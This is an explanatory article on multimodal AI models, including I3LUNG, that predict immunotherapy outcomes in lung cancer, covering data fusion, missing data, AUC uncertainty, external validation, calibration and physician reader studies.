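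In *AI multimodal tool highlights host and ghost biomarkers for guiding immunotherapy decisions*, Miskovic, Mazzeo and colleagues (2025) started with 1,031 patients from the Italian APOLLO 11 network. They had scan features for 330 patients and detailed blood immune-cell counts for 154, but only 74 patients had every kind of data. A pretrained neural network produced 4,000 features per scan, which the researchers cut to 15. A model using only the scans still had an AUC of 0.54 for identifying patients with very poor outcomes, barely better than guessing.

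In early fusion, the kind of data with the most inputs can also outweigh the rest. *Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction* (Captier, Lerousseau and colleagues, 2025) studied 317 patients at the Institut Curie in Paris who had pembrolizumab as their first treatment, 196 of them with chemotherapy. The researchers calculated 30 clinical features, 30 from PET/CT scans, 34 from gene activity and 134 from slides. More than half of the inputs came from slides, which were among the weakest predictors. In one version of early fusion, the researchers kept only 40 features, divided equally among the kinds of data, and dropped any that closely matched a better one. Without this step, early fusion with a linear model was the only method whose average performance did not consistently rise as they added more kinds of data.

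Intermediate fusion requires estimating more weights from the same patients. If pretrained networks describe a scan with 512 numbers and a slide with 768, a layer that reduces these 1,280 numbers to 100 has 128,000 weights, too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred patients. To limit this problem, researchers can keep the pretrained networks fixed, penalise large weights, or stop training when results on a separate group of patients stop improving. Late fusion is less prone to this problem because each of its models handles only one kind of data.

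### When a patient lacks a scan or a slide

Only 80 of the 317 French patients had all four kinds of data, and they were fitter than the others. One of the 80 had a recorded ECOG grade of 2 or worse, compared with 35 of the other 237. Median progression-free survival was 386 days for the 80 and 296 days for the whole cohort. Discarding incomplete records would therefore have removed about three-quarters of the patients, including most of the frail ones.

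Early fusion needs a value in every column. For linear models, Captier and colleagues filled in a missing kind of data with zeros, which after rescaling amounts to assuming the patient was typical. For a random survival forest, they entered each missing feature twice, once as a very high number and once as a very low one. A tree could then send patients without a slide to whichever side of a split worked better.

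Late fusion can average whatever predictions are available. Without a slide, the invented patient's average would be (70 + 55) ÷ 2, or about 63%, instead of 55%. The patient's risk appears to rise only because the lowest prediction is missing, so scores based on different sets of data are not fully comparable.

A model from Memorial Sloan Kettering uses a weighted average instead. Vanguri, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal integration of radiology, pathology and genomics for prediction of response*, trained a network that gives each kind of data a risk score r and an attention weight a, both of which depend on the patient:

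score = (a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + a₃r₃) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)

If a kind of data is missing, a *mask* sets its weight to 0. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the invented patient would score about 60% with the slide and 64% without it. The method resembles late fusion, but it trains the risk scores and the weights together.

#### A network that ignores missing values

The same idea can work for single missing values, such as one blood test. *Handling Missing Modalities in Multimodal Survival Prediction for Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Ruffini, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a "missing-aware" network built using data from 179 patients in Rome. They had stage II–III tumours that surgeons could not remove, and received radiation and chemotherapy intended to cure. Fewer than a quarter had immunotherapy afterwards, so the study is more useful for its method than as evidence about advanced disease. Nearly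 all the patients had a CT scan, but only 60 had a slide and 41 had a scan, a slide and clinical data.

Pretrained networks first turn each scan and slide into a list of numbers. A separate network for each kind of data then gives every input its own vector, using a fixed placeholder for any missing value. Attention layers update each vector with a weighted average of the others, so the meaning of one input can depend on the rest. The layers compute these weights from relevance scores, using the same formula that combines the tiles of a slide.

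The network uses a mask to keep the placeholder for a missing input from receiving any weight. The mask adds minus infinity to the input's relevance score, and because e^(−∞) is 0, the weight becomes 0. For example, if three inputs have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second input is missing, the weights become 0.88, 0 and 0.12. Another mask stops the missing input from collecting information from the others. The network then joins the condensed clinical, scan and slide data by intermediate fusion and calculates one risk score.

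With all three kinds of data, the C-index was 0.744 for intermediate fusion, 0.733 for early fusion and 0.715 for late fusion. These differences are small compared with the margins of error of about ±0.04. Late fusion of only scans and slides reached 0.740, and the best scan-only model reached 0.702. It is also unclear how much joint training contributed, because the paper describes the three separate networks as fixed in one passage and trainable in another.

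The network handled missing data well. Its C-index stayed above 0.66 when the researchers removed any one kind of data from all the test patients. But some clinical data, such as side effects and later immunotherapy, can't be known before treatment. If the model used them, its scores overstate how well it can predict outcomes at the start. Masking missing data also doesn't recover the information, and the slide network learned only from patients who had slides.

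### What a fair test of added value requires

Scanning slides and sequencing genes cost money and take time, so the extra data have to improve on predictions from the information a hospital already has. Testing this fairly means comparing the combined model with the best simple model, on the same patients and for the same outcome. A high AUC for the combined model alone is not enough, including I3LUNG's 0.88, which was not fully reproduced in outside patients. A model that uses only clinical facts and blood tests can often predict better than PD-L1, so a combined model that beats PD-L1 has not shown that the extra data help.

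| Study | Outcome | Patients scored | AUC, combined model | AUC, best single kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguri and colleagues | Tumour response | 247 | 0.80 | 0.73 (PD-L1) |
| Captier and colleagues | Death within a year | 77 | 0.81 | 0.75 (gene activity) |
| Provenzano and colleagues | Survival to 24 months | 41 | 0.79 | 0.72 (clinical data) |
| Miskovic and colleagues | Very poor outcome | 74 | 0.78 | 0.77 (immune cells in blood) |

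The combined models all have an AUC of about 0.8, but they predict different outcomes in different patients, so they are not necessarily equally good. The difference between the last two columns is more informative. It ranges from 0.01 to 0.07 and depends heavily on the comparison each study chose.

The Milan study by Provenzano and colleagues shows why that choice matters. The researchers used early fusion to combine CT features with clinical data, and compared the result with PD-L1 and with clinical data alone. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Study supports radiomics in predicting immunotherapy effectiveness in advanced NSCLC* emphasised the improvement over PD-L1, which had an AUC of 0.56 for 24-month survival, compared with 0.79 for the combined model. Clinical data alone reached 0.72, so adding the CT features raised the AUC by 0.07.

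Even that gain is uncertain, because the study makes the right comparison but is too small to settle whether adding scans helps. The P value was 0.14, which means that if the scans added nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. With 41 test patients, the margin of error around the AUC of 0.79 runs from roughly 0.64 to 0.94. Only 84 of the 298 patients with a known outcome had lived for 24 months, and the researchers removed 94 of the others to balance the groups before setting the test patients aside, so the test patients were not an ordinary sample. For clinical benefit, a measure based mainly on tumour response, the combined model and the clinical model were within 0.01 of each other.

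### Gains over PD-L1 and gains over clinical data

An early study, published by Sloan Kettering in 2022, showed that combining data could work. All the patients had stage IV disease and received a checkpoint inhibitor without chemotherapy, and a quarter of them responded. The model combined CT features, mutations and slides stained for PD-L1. Its AUC of 0.80 was well above the 0.61 for tumour mutational burden, but its margin of error (0.74 to 0.86) overlapped with PD-L1's (0.65 to 0.81).

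Vanguri and colleagues did not report an AUC for a model based on clinical facts and blood tests, so their study does not show whether the combined model predicts better than that simpler one. When they put the combined score into a Cox model with the derived neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, albumin, age and other clinical facts, the score remained strongly linked to outcome. This suggests that the score contains information that blood tests lack, but it does not show how much the score would improve a prediction. The comparisons between kinds of data also involve different patients, because only 187 of the 247 had usable scan features and only 105 had features from the PD-L1 slides. All the results for the combined model come from cross-validation at one hospital.

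The French study comes closer to a fair test. Captier and colleagues trained their models on the whole cohort but compared them only on patients with all four kinds of data. For overall survival, the best combination was clinical data with gene activity, which had a C-index of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the best model using clinical data alone. The difference was statistically significant. Adding scans and slides did not improve the result further, so the benefit came from gene activity testing, which few hospitals do routinely.

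The result for death within a year is less convincing. The combined model's AUC of 0.81 was significantly higher than a clinical model's, but that clinical model appears to be a tree-based one with an AUC of only 0.59. A logistic regression on the same clinical data reached 0.73. The researchers also tried eight fusion methods on 11 combinations of data, so the best of the 88 results is probably partly luck. For progression, the best combinations did not differ significantly from models that used one kind of data.

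A score that combined clinical data, slides and gene activity identified more of the patients who died early than a score based on clinical data alone, but it was no better at identifying those who would do well. The researchers used each patient's available data to divide 265 patients into four equal groups by predicted risk. In the combined score's highest-risk group, 52% died within a year, compared with 40% in the clinical score's. In the lowest-risk group, 14% died within a year with either score. The researchers had again chosen the best of many models, and they had no patients from another hospital to test it on.

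The best fusion method differed between the French and American studies. In the Sloan Kettering data, averaging the predictions of separate models gave an AUC of 0.72, slightly below that of PD-L1 alone. In the French data, averaging worked best for predicting overall survival and death within a year, but no method was best for all four outcomes. The French researchers examined how averaging affected predictions of death within a year for 77 patients. In 14 of them, the gene data favoured the wrong prediction, but the scans and clinical data corrected it. In another six, the gene data favoured the correct prediction, but the other data made the combined prediction wrong.

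Miskovic and colleagues found almost no benefit from combining data. The count of immune cells in the blood accounted for nearly all of the predictive performance. Adding other data raised the AUC by 0.01, much less than the variation of about 0.13 between rounds of cross-validation. Their abstract gives no AUC for clinical data alone, so it doesn't show whether the immune-cell count improves on an ordinary blood count. This would be useful to know because a blood test is easier to repeat than a biopsy.

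PET scans might add more than CT features from a single tumour, because they show active cancer throughout the body. In the French study, the scan models relied mainly on the total volume of active tumour, though their best AUC for death within a year was only 0.62. ESMO's *A multimodal AI model shows promise in predicting survival in NSCLC* reported in 2026 that an AI framework called DANTES can predict progression-free survival better when PET scans are added to clinical data. This is the right comparison, but it doesn't establish that PET improves predictions without the size of the gain and evidence that both models were scored on the same patients.

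Results for CT scans remain mixed. The data company BC Platforms published a preliminary analysis of the CIAN Lung patient cohort. Adding CT features did not significantly improve predictions of progression-free survival, but it let the researchers use fewer clinical inputs without losing accuracy.

*Clinician-deployable deep hypergraph model integrating clinical and CT radiomics predicts immunotherapy outcomes* provides the strongest evidence for adding CT. It covers 1,379 patients from five Chinese hospitals and Memorial Sloan Kettering. Its model links patients with similar clinical data and describes each patient by CT features, so a prediction can also draw on the scans of similar patients. The model outperformed both a clinical model and a CT model, with P values below 0.0001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is the right comparison, made in a much larger group, but the P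 values don't show how large the gain is. The model's C-indices for overall survival were between 0.69 and 0.71, close to the 0.68 that the APOLLO 11 network obtained from clinical and laboratory data alone in different patients.

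## How accurate the models were, and what happened at other hospitals

Two accounts of the 2026 study, both published on 14 September, give different impressions of how well the models worked. UChicago Medicine reports an AUC of 0.77 for the model that uses clinical and blood data, and 0.88 for the model that adds CT scans and tissue slides. Yesil, a doctor and clinical biochemist, also reports the 0.77, but says that accuracy fell to between 0.55 and 0.72 in external validation and that adding scans and slides did not improve predictions for new patients.

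### Which patients each figure comes from

A test set usually comes from the same hospitals as the training data. External validation is a harder test because it uses patients from other hospitals, so *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes*, a review of imaging models, treats the two separately.

| Model | Patients | AUC | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical and blood | Test set | Up to 0.77 | Both |
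| Clinical and blood | External validation | 0.55 to 0.72 | Yesil |
| Clinical, blood, CT and slides | Not stated | 0.88 | UChicago Medicine |

The test result suggests that the model is useful at hospitals like those that supplied its training data. The external results suggest that it could be nearly as good or almost useless at another hospital, which would have to test it on its own patients to find out.

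The 0.77 is the best of several results, and the 0.55 is the worst of another several. The team built two families of models and predicted both response and survival, so both figures are probably partly luck, and the typical drop was probably smaller than the gap between 0.77 and 0.55. Neither account says which outcome each figure refers to or where the external patients came from. The team may have held out some of its own six centres, as it did for the 2024 slide model, or found patients elsewhere.

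In the release, Garassino describes the I3LUNG framework as "validated across diverse healthcare systems and populations". That is fair if "validated" means tested, but the framework failed the test where its AUC was 0.55. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* warns that a model from a specialist hospital may give invalid risk estimates at a regional hospital, or even at a specialist hospital in another country. This matters for I3LUNG because much of its training data came from large cancer centres, while Garassino expects community physicians to use it.

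### The gain from scans and slides

Yesil writes that the multimodal models showed promise only in the early stages, and not in the test set or the external patients. The simplest way to reconcile this with the increase from 0.77 to 0.88 is to assume that the 0.88 comes from the training patients, perhaps from cross-validation. If both figures came from the same test patients, an improvement that large would have been obvious in the test set.

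The 0.88 could also come from a small group with complete data, in which a gap of 0.11 might be due to chance, or from a different outcome that is easier to predict. Under any of these explanations, it wouldn't be good evidence that scans and slides help. A hospital deciding whether to pay for slide scanning should give more weight to the external result, which showed no clear benefit. But if few external patients had both a scan and a slide, the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

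### Better than five single markers

The models also outperformed PD-L1, ECOG grade, NLR, LDH and LIPI, presumably in the test set. Neither account reports the markers' AUCs or whether the models still outperformed them in the external patients. If PD-L1's AUC also fell to about 0.5 in those patients, as it did in the test of the slide model Path-IO, even a weak model could have outperformed it.

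A model that combines several markers can fairly easily beat each one alone. Suppose four markers each have an AUC of 0.65, are independent of one another, and follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without the outcome. The best weighted sum of the four then has an AUC of 0.78. Real markers are correlated, because frail patients tend to have both high NLR and high LDH, so the sum would do less well. But simple addition could still account for much of the models' advantage over single markers. LIPI combines markers only crudely, so a better comparison would be a logistic regression on the same few markers, tested on the same patients.

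### How much an AUC can vary by chance

Another sample of patients from the same hospitals would give a slightly different AUC. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for this uncertainty in 1982. It gives the standard error (SE), the typical distance between the AUC in a sample and the true value:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₂)}

Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A)

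Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A)

A is the AUC, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients with and without the outcome. Q₁ estimates the chance that two random patients with the outcome both score above a random patient without it. Q₂ estimates the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores above two random patients without it. The formula includes both because the pairs of patients compared in an AUC aren't independent, and one badly scored patient can put many pairs in the wrong order.

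The 2023 Milan model had an AUC of 0.82 for six-month survival in 48 test patients, of whom 26 survived and 22 died. The calculation is:

A² = 0.672, Q₁ = 0.82 ÷ 1.18 = 0.695, Q₂ = 1.345 ÷ 1.82 = 0.739

SE = √[(0.148 + 25 × 0.0225 + 21 × 0.0665) ÷ (26 × 22)] = √(2.107 ÷ 572) = 0.061

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 0.70 to 0.94. That range is too wide to tell whether the model is mediocre or excellent.

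The margin shrinks slowly as the sample grows. For an AUC of 0.77, if 40% of patients have the outcome, the formula gives:

| Test patients | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

Neither account gives the sizes of I3LUNG's test and external groups, so the sizes used here are invented to show how much chance could affect the results. With 200 external patients, an AUC of 0.72 would have a margin of error from 0.65 to 0.79. That range includes 0.77, the clinical and blood model's figure, so the best external result might not reflect a real fall. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the worst external result, an AUC of 0.55, because even with only 50 patients its range would be 0.38 to 0.72. If the 0.88 came from 50 patients with complete data, its range would also reach down to 0.77.

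Margins this wide are common in published work. *Reduced classical probiotic-associated butyrate biosynthetic potential predicts early primary resistance* describes a model that uses gut bacteria to predict which lung cancer patients will resist immunotherapy from the start. In 40 external patients, its AUC was 0.726, with a margin of 0.559 to 0.894. A clinical model scored 0.624 in the same patients, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The researchers rated their external validation as having a high risk of bias because it included so few patients.

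The formula also accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled. Testing the model on thousands of patients from the same six hospitals would give a very narrow margin of error, but it would not show how the model performs at a seventh hospital.

### Why accuracy falls at another hospital

Yesil attributes the fall to "population differences", which could mean several things. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* uses *case mix* to mean the patients' characteristics, the treatments they receive and how often the outcome occurs. It notes that a different case mix can change a model's performance even if every input affects risk the same way everywhere.

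For example, a model can lose accuracy simply because the patients at the new hospital are more alike. Suppose a model knows each patient's exact chance of dying within a year, and two hospitals each have 300 patients:

| Chance of dying within a year | Patients at hospital A | Patients at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 |
| 40% | 100 | 240 |
| 70% | 100 | 30 |
| AUC of the model | 0.78 | 0.61 |

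At each hospital, 120 patients die, and the model's probabilities are exactly right. The AUC is lower at hospital B only because most of its patients have the same risk, so the model has little to rank. I3LUNG's AUC could have fallen for the same reason if its training patients ranged from fit people on a first treatment to frail people on a third, while an external hospital contributed mainly fit people on a first treatment.

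Hospitals can differ in this way even within one country. *CRUX (2026)* used data on 2,157 people who had surgery for lung cancer at five South Korean hospitals. After comparing the hospitals, the researchers chose one for external validation whose patients had more severe disease and a higher death rate from cancer. This makes the test demanding. Readers can also see how the external patients differ, which they can't from either account of I3LUNG.

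How well an input predicts outcomes can depend on the treatment. A low PD-L1 score is a bad sign for a patient on immunotherapy alone, but less so if chemotherapy is also shrinking the tumour. A model trained mostly on patients who received immunotherapy alone would give PD-L1 too much weight at a hospital where most patients also receive chemotherapy. The choice of checkpoint inhibitor may matter too. In one patient group, Liang and colleagues found that a gene-expression model called IRNet predicted response better for drugs that block PD-L1 than for drugs that block PD-1.

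Laboratories also use different test methods, so the upper limit of normal for LDH might be 250 units at one and 480 at another. A result of 400 would then be high at the first and normal at the second, but a model that uses the raw number would treat the two results as the same. LIPI avoids this problem because it compares each result with the laboratory's own limit. Researchers can do the same for a model by dividing each result by the local limit.

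Hospitals can also measure the outcome differently. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* notes that what counts as the correct answer for an immunotherapy model depends on the treatment and when the outcome is assessed. For example, hospitals that scan more often record progression earlier.

In all these cases, the model might have learned something true of its training patients that doesn't apply elsewhere. *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group* gives an example from a model for sick children arriving at hospitals in East Africa. When the researchers refitted the model at new sites, the effect of age changed direction, and heart rate and swelling, which the original model relied on, were no longer significant predictors.

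Researchers can find out why a model does badly at another hospital by training a new model on that hospital's patients and testing it by cross-validation. If the new model also does badly, those patients are hard to rank with the available inputs, and the original model isn't the cause. If the new model does much better, the original learned the wrong relationships for that hospital, and local retraining could help. This check would show whether the team can improve on I3LUNG's AUC of 0.55, but neither account mentions one.

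### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

A model can keep the same AUC at a new hospital and still give doctors misleading probabilities, because the AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted 30% chance of response do respond.

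Suppose a model gives every patient either an 80% or a 20% chance of response. Its predictions are right on average at hospital A, where half of the patients respond. At hospital B only a fifth of patients respond, perhaps because more patients there have already had other treatments.

| Predicted chance of response | Hospital A: responded | Hospital B: responded |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 of 100 (80%) | 32 of 64 (50%) |
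| 20% | 20 of 100 (20%) | 8 of 136 (6%) |
| All patients | 100 of 200 (50%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The AUC is 0.80 at both hospitals, because in each one 80% of responders got the high score and 80% of non-responders got the low one. But at hospital B, a predicted 80% chance of responding is much too high. If a doctor there gives immunotherapy alone only to patients with a predicted chance above 70%, expecting most of them to respond, half will not respond.

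A hospital can easily correct this kind of error once it has outcomes from enough of its own patients to estimate the error's size. At hospital B, the true odds of response are a quarter of the predicted odds in both groups. In a logistic regression, subtracting 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) from every patient's total z corrects all the probabilities. This subtraction doesn't change the order of the patients, so it can't improve an AUC of 0.55.

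The child triage model still ranked children well at the new sites, but it predicted too many bad outcomes at several of them because fewer children there needed admission. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a heart disease model that overestimates risk by widely varying amounts in different settings, so no single correction would work for all hospitals.

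Calibration can also fail when the outcome is equally common at both hospitals. *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure* applied a model from one hospital to 127 patients at another with a similar rate of hospital admission. Researchers measure the mismatch by fitting a line:

true log-odds = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. At the second hospital the intercept was −0.53 and the slope was 0.81, so a predicted risk of 30% corresponded to a true risk of a little over 20%. The AUC also fell from 0.73 to 0.65, but this could be due to chance. Only 29 of the 127 patients had the outcome, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower AUC, calculated with Hanley and McNeil's formula, is 0.53 to 0.77, which includes the earlier value.

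Neither UChicago Medicine nor Yesil mentions calibration, so their figures show how well the I3LUNG models rank patients, but not whether a percentage the tool might display for an individual is reliable.

### External validation of other immunotherapy models

*Translational Gaps in Immuno-AI* (Oisakede, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI models that predict the effects or side effects of checkpoint inhibitors. Only 16 studies (28%) assessed calibration, and 49 (86%) set no threshold at which a doctor should act on the prediction. According to the review, models that combine several kinds of data were the least consistently validated on patients from outside the original dataset and the most prone to overfitting.

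The reviewers also judged whether flaws in each study's design could have distorted its results. They rated 38 studies (67%) as having a high risk of bias overall, and 44 as having a high risk in their statistical analysis. Under the review's own rule, a high rating in any one area makes the whole study high-risk, so at least 44 studies should have been rated high-risk overall. The review also lists AUCs above 0.85 for SCORPIO and LORIS, although their published figures are about 0.75. These errors are a reason for some caution about the review's exact counts, but errors of this size would not change the overall picture.

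Oisakede and colleagues cite an analysis of AI across oncology in which 104 of 315 studies (33%) included external validation. I3LUNG did more than most by testing its model externally. The results were disappointing, and without them the model's AUC of 0.77 would have made it seem more reliable.

Deep-IO, a slide model for advanced NSCLC, is a close comparison because it was built on 614 American patients and tested on 344 Europeans, all of whom took immunotherapy alone. Its AUC fell from 0.75 in the internal test set to 0.66 in the Europeans, and adding PD-L1 raised the European figure only to 0.70. *AI Model May Predict Immunotherapy Responses in Advanced NSCLC* (Conroy, 2025) reports that 26% of the American patients and 28% of the European patients responded, so a difference in response rates can't explain the fall. Chance probably can't explain all of it either, because 0.75 lies outside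 the margin of error around 0.66, which runs from about 0.59 to 0.73.

Gene-expression models have done worse. Of the nine that Liang and colleagues tested on new patients, the five that use bulk RNA performed at or near chance in most groups, and none was consistently the best. The four that use RNA measured in individual cells did somewhat better, but their results also varied widely. The AUC of the strongest, PRECISE, ranged from 0.45 to 0.87.

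Other reviews reach similar conclusions with less detail. *Artificial intelligence for predictive biomarker discovery in immuno-oncology (2023)*, which Prelaj led before the I3LUNG results came out, found no study with strong enough evidence to change practice immediately and called for prospective trials planned in advance. *AI biomarkers show promise for predicting cancer immunotherapy response (2026)*, a news item from November, reports that a review found "promising, though variable, performance" across tumour types, but it gives no figures and does not name the review, so it adds little evidence.

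Some models have kept their accuracy. One cited by Oisakede and colleagues, for patients who receive immunotherapy before lung surgery, had an AUC of 0.77 internally and 0.75 externally. *Artificial intelligence–enabled multi-omics biomarkers for immune checkpoint blockade* describes a lung cancer model that combines CT scans with blood markers of inflammation and had AUCs of about 0.82 to 0.86 at several hospitals in Europe and China. If those figures hold up, even a model that uses scans can avoid a large fall in accuracy. I3LUNG's best external result was 0.05 below its test result, a fall within the range of these other models. Its worst was 0.22 below, a much larger fall than Deep-IO's.

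## How physicians did with and without the tool

Physicians would use a model like I3LUNG's alongside their own judgement, so the team also tested whether it improves that judgement. Twenty physicians, ten lung cancer experts and ten from other specialties, reviewed 100 real patient cases, first without the tool and then with it. Their score for identifying patients who would respond rose from 0.72 to 0.87, according to UChicago Medicine. The physicians from other specialties gained most, but Tgcom24 reports that all the specialists benefited.

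Yesil notes that the tool used only clinical facts and blood tests. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes an early version of the project's software for physicians, which predicts overall and progression-free survival and shows how accurate each prediction is. It is unclear whether the 20 physicians had the same display.

### What rose from 0.72 to 0.87

UChicago Medicine writes that the tool improved physicians' "sensitivity" from "an AUC of 0.72 to 0.87", but sensitivity and AUC are different measures. If the figures are AUCs, physicians using the tool ranked a random responder above a random non-responder 87% of the time. If they are sensitivities, physicians using the tool identified 87% of the responders, which could be only because it led them to predict a response more often.

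Suppose a physician judges 100 responders and 100 non-responders. Without the tool, the physician correctly identifies 72 responders and 75 non-responders. With it, the physician predicts response more often, and so correctly identifies 87 responders but only 50 non-responders. Sensitivity rises from 72% to 87%, but total correct predictions fall from 147 to 137. For yes-or-no predictions, the AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it also falls, from 0.74 to 0.69.

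A study of lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be cancer, properly reported both AUC and sensitivity. With AI support, the readers' AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.89, according to AuntMinnie's *AI aids CT lung screening by assessing suspicious lung nodules*. Their sensitivity rose from 94.1% to 97.9% at a 5% cancer-risk threshold, and from 52.3% to 63.1% at a 65% threshold. Each AUC therefore corresponded to very different sensitivities, depending on the threshold.

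The I3LUNG figures are more likely to be AUCs, with "sensitivity" used loosely to mean skill, but this needs confirming.

### Physicians with the tool did better than the tool

If 0.87 is an AUC, it is surprisingly high, because the clinical and blood model alone had an AUC of at most 0.77 in the test set. Physicians may have information that the model lacks, so they could do better with its help than it did alone, but there is a limit to how much combining two imperfect sources can improve predictions.

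To estimate the limit, assume that each source's scores follow bell curves of equal width in responders and non-responders. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is:

d = √2 × z(AUC)

Here z(AUC) is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. The distance is 0.82 for an AUC of 0.72 and 1.04 for an AUC of 0.77. If the physicians' errors had nothing to do with the model's, the best possible combination would have:

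d = √(0.82² + 1.04²) = 1.32

This corresponds to an AUC of 0.83. The real limit is probably lower because physicians and the model both use information such as the ECOG grade, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes.

The model may therefore have done better on these 100 cases than on the test set. The difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error around an AUC of 0.77 would run from 0.67 to 0.87 if 40 of the 100 patients responded. Or some of the cases may have come from the model's training data. The two figures may also refer to different outcomes, since the physicians' figure is for response and the model's may be for survival.

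The physicians' score of 0.72 without the tool is as important as the 0.87. The team compared its models mainly with single markers such as PD-L1, but oncologists don't predict outcomes from PD-L1 alone. Without the tool, twenty physicians, half of them not lung cancer experts, scored within 0.05 of the model's best test result, though perhaps on different patients and a different outcome.

### Agreement between physicians

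Agreement between the physicians rose from "slight" to "moderate". These words usually refer to *kappa*, a measure of how much more often people agree than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa, the version for two people, is:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two physicians each predict that half of the patients will respond. If they chose at random, they would both say yes for 25% of patients and both say no for another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 55% of patients, kappa is (0.55 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.10. If they agree on 75%, it is 0.50.

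On the most common scale, kappa values up to 0.20 mean slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, and 0.41 to 0.60 moderate. If chance agreement was 50%, the I3LUNG physicians would have gone from agreeing on at most 60% of cases to at least 70%. Neither UChicago Medicine nor Yesil gives the kappa values or the method for extending kappa to 20 people.

Kappa also depends on how often the physicians predict each outcome. If two physicians each expect 90% of patients not to respond, they will agree by chance on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17, which counts as slight agreement.

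#### Agreement can rise without accuracy

UChicago Medicine suggests that the rise in agreement reflects more consistent clinical reasoning. But physicians will also agree more if they all follow the same tool, whether or not its predictions are right.

If two physicians each followed the tool in 70% of cases and guessed at random in the rest, and the tool predicted a response for half of the patients, each physician's answer would match the tool's 85% of the time. The two physicians would agree with each other in 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of cases. Their kappa would be 0.49, which is moderate, compared with 0 if they guessed in every case. The calculation doesn't involve the tool's accuracy, so the result would be the same if the tool's predictions were random.

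The I3LUNG physicians' accuracy apparently rose along with their agreement, so the tool was of some use on those 100 cases. At a hospital where its AUC is 0.55, agreement could rise just as much while accuracy barely improved.

This kind of agreement can even do harm, because hospitals often discuss difficult cases in a group so that one doctor can catch another's mistake. If three physicians are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If all three copy a tool that is right 70% of the time, they never disagree, and the majority is right only as often as the tool.

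### What reading the cases twice leaves open

The physicians always read the cases without the tool first. When they read them again with the tool, they had already practiced the task and had more time to think, and they may have noticed something they had missed. Some of the gain might have appeared even if they had reread the cases without the tool.

Some details that would help to judge the experiment are missing from both accounts:

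| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Cases per physician | If everyone read all 100, there were 2,000 judgements per round. If each read five, there were 100. |
| Time between readings | Physicians remember cases they have just read. |
| A group that read twice without the tool | Its gain would show the effect of a second look. |
| Whether the cases were in the training data | The tool would look too accurate on them. |
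| Results when the tool was wrong | An average gain can hide harm to some patients. |

Researchers often separate readings with and without AI by several weeks. In *AI-assisted lung nodule detection on computed tomography*, for example, 14 radiologists read all 300 scans both ways, four weeks apart. An immediate second reading can be reasonable because it resembles a clinic where physicians form an opinion and then consult the tool, but it needs a comparison group.

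The cases may also be unusually favourable to the tool. If they came from the six centres that supplied the training data, those data would reflect the same laboratories, treatments and record-keeping, even if they did not include these patients.

Finally, the physicians made predictions but did not treat anyone. A wrong answer had no consequences, and they could not examine patients or ask about their recent health. A physician may be more cautious about a tool's advice when a patient's life depends on it, or may rely on it more when tired.

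### When the advice is wrong

A tool with an AUC of 0.77 makes many mistakes, so its value depends partly on whether physicians notice them. Experiments in other areas of medicine suggest that physicians often miss such mistakes.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who had less expertise in reading X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI system. Radiologists did 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice.

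The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as much. Asking physicians whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to measure how much they rely on it. The study had no readings without advice, so some of the errors might have occurred anyway.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on mammograms that found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

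| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was.

Wrong advice may do less harm when people commit to an answer before they see it, as the I3LUNG physicians did. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared the same people's readings of X-rays before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, though the tasks and readers also differed.

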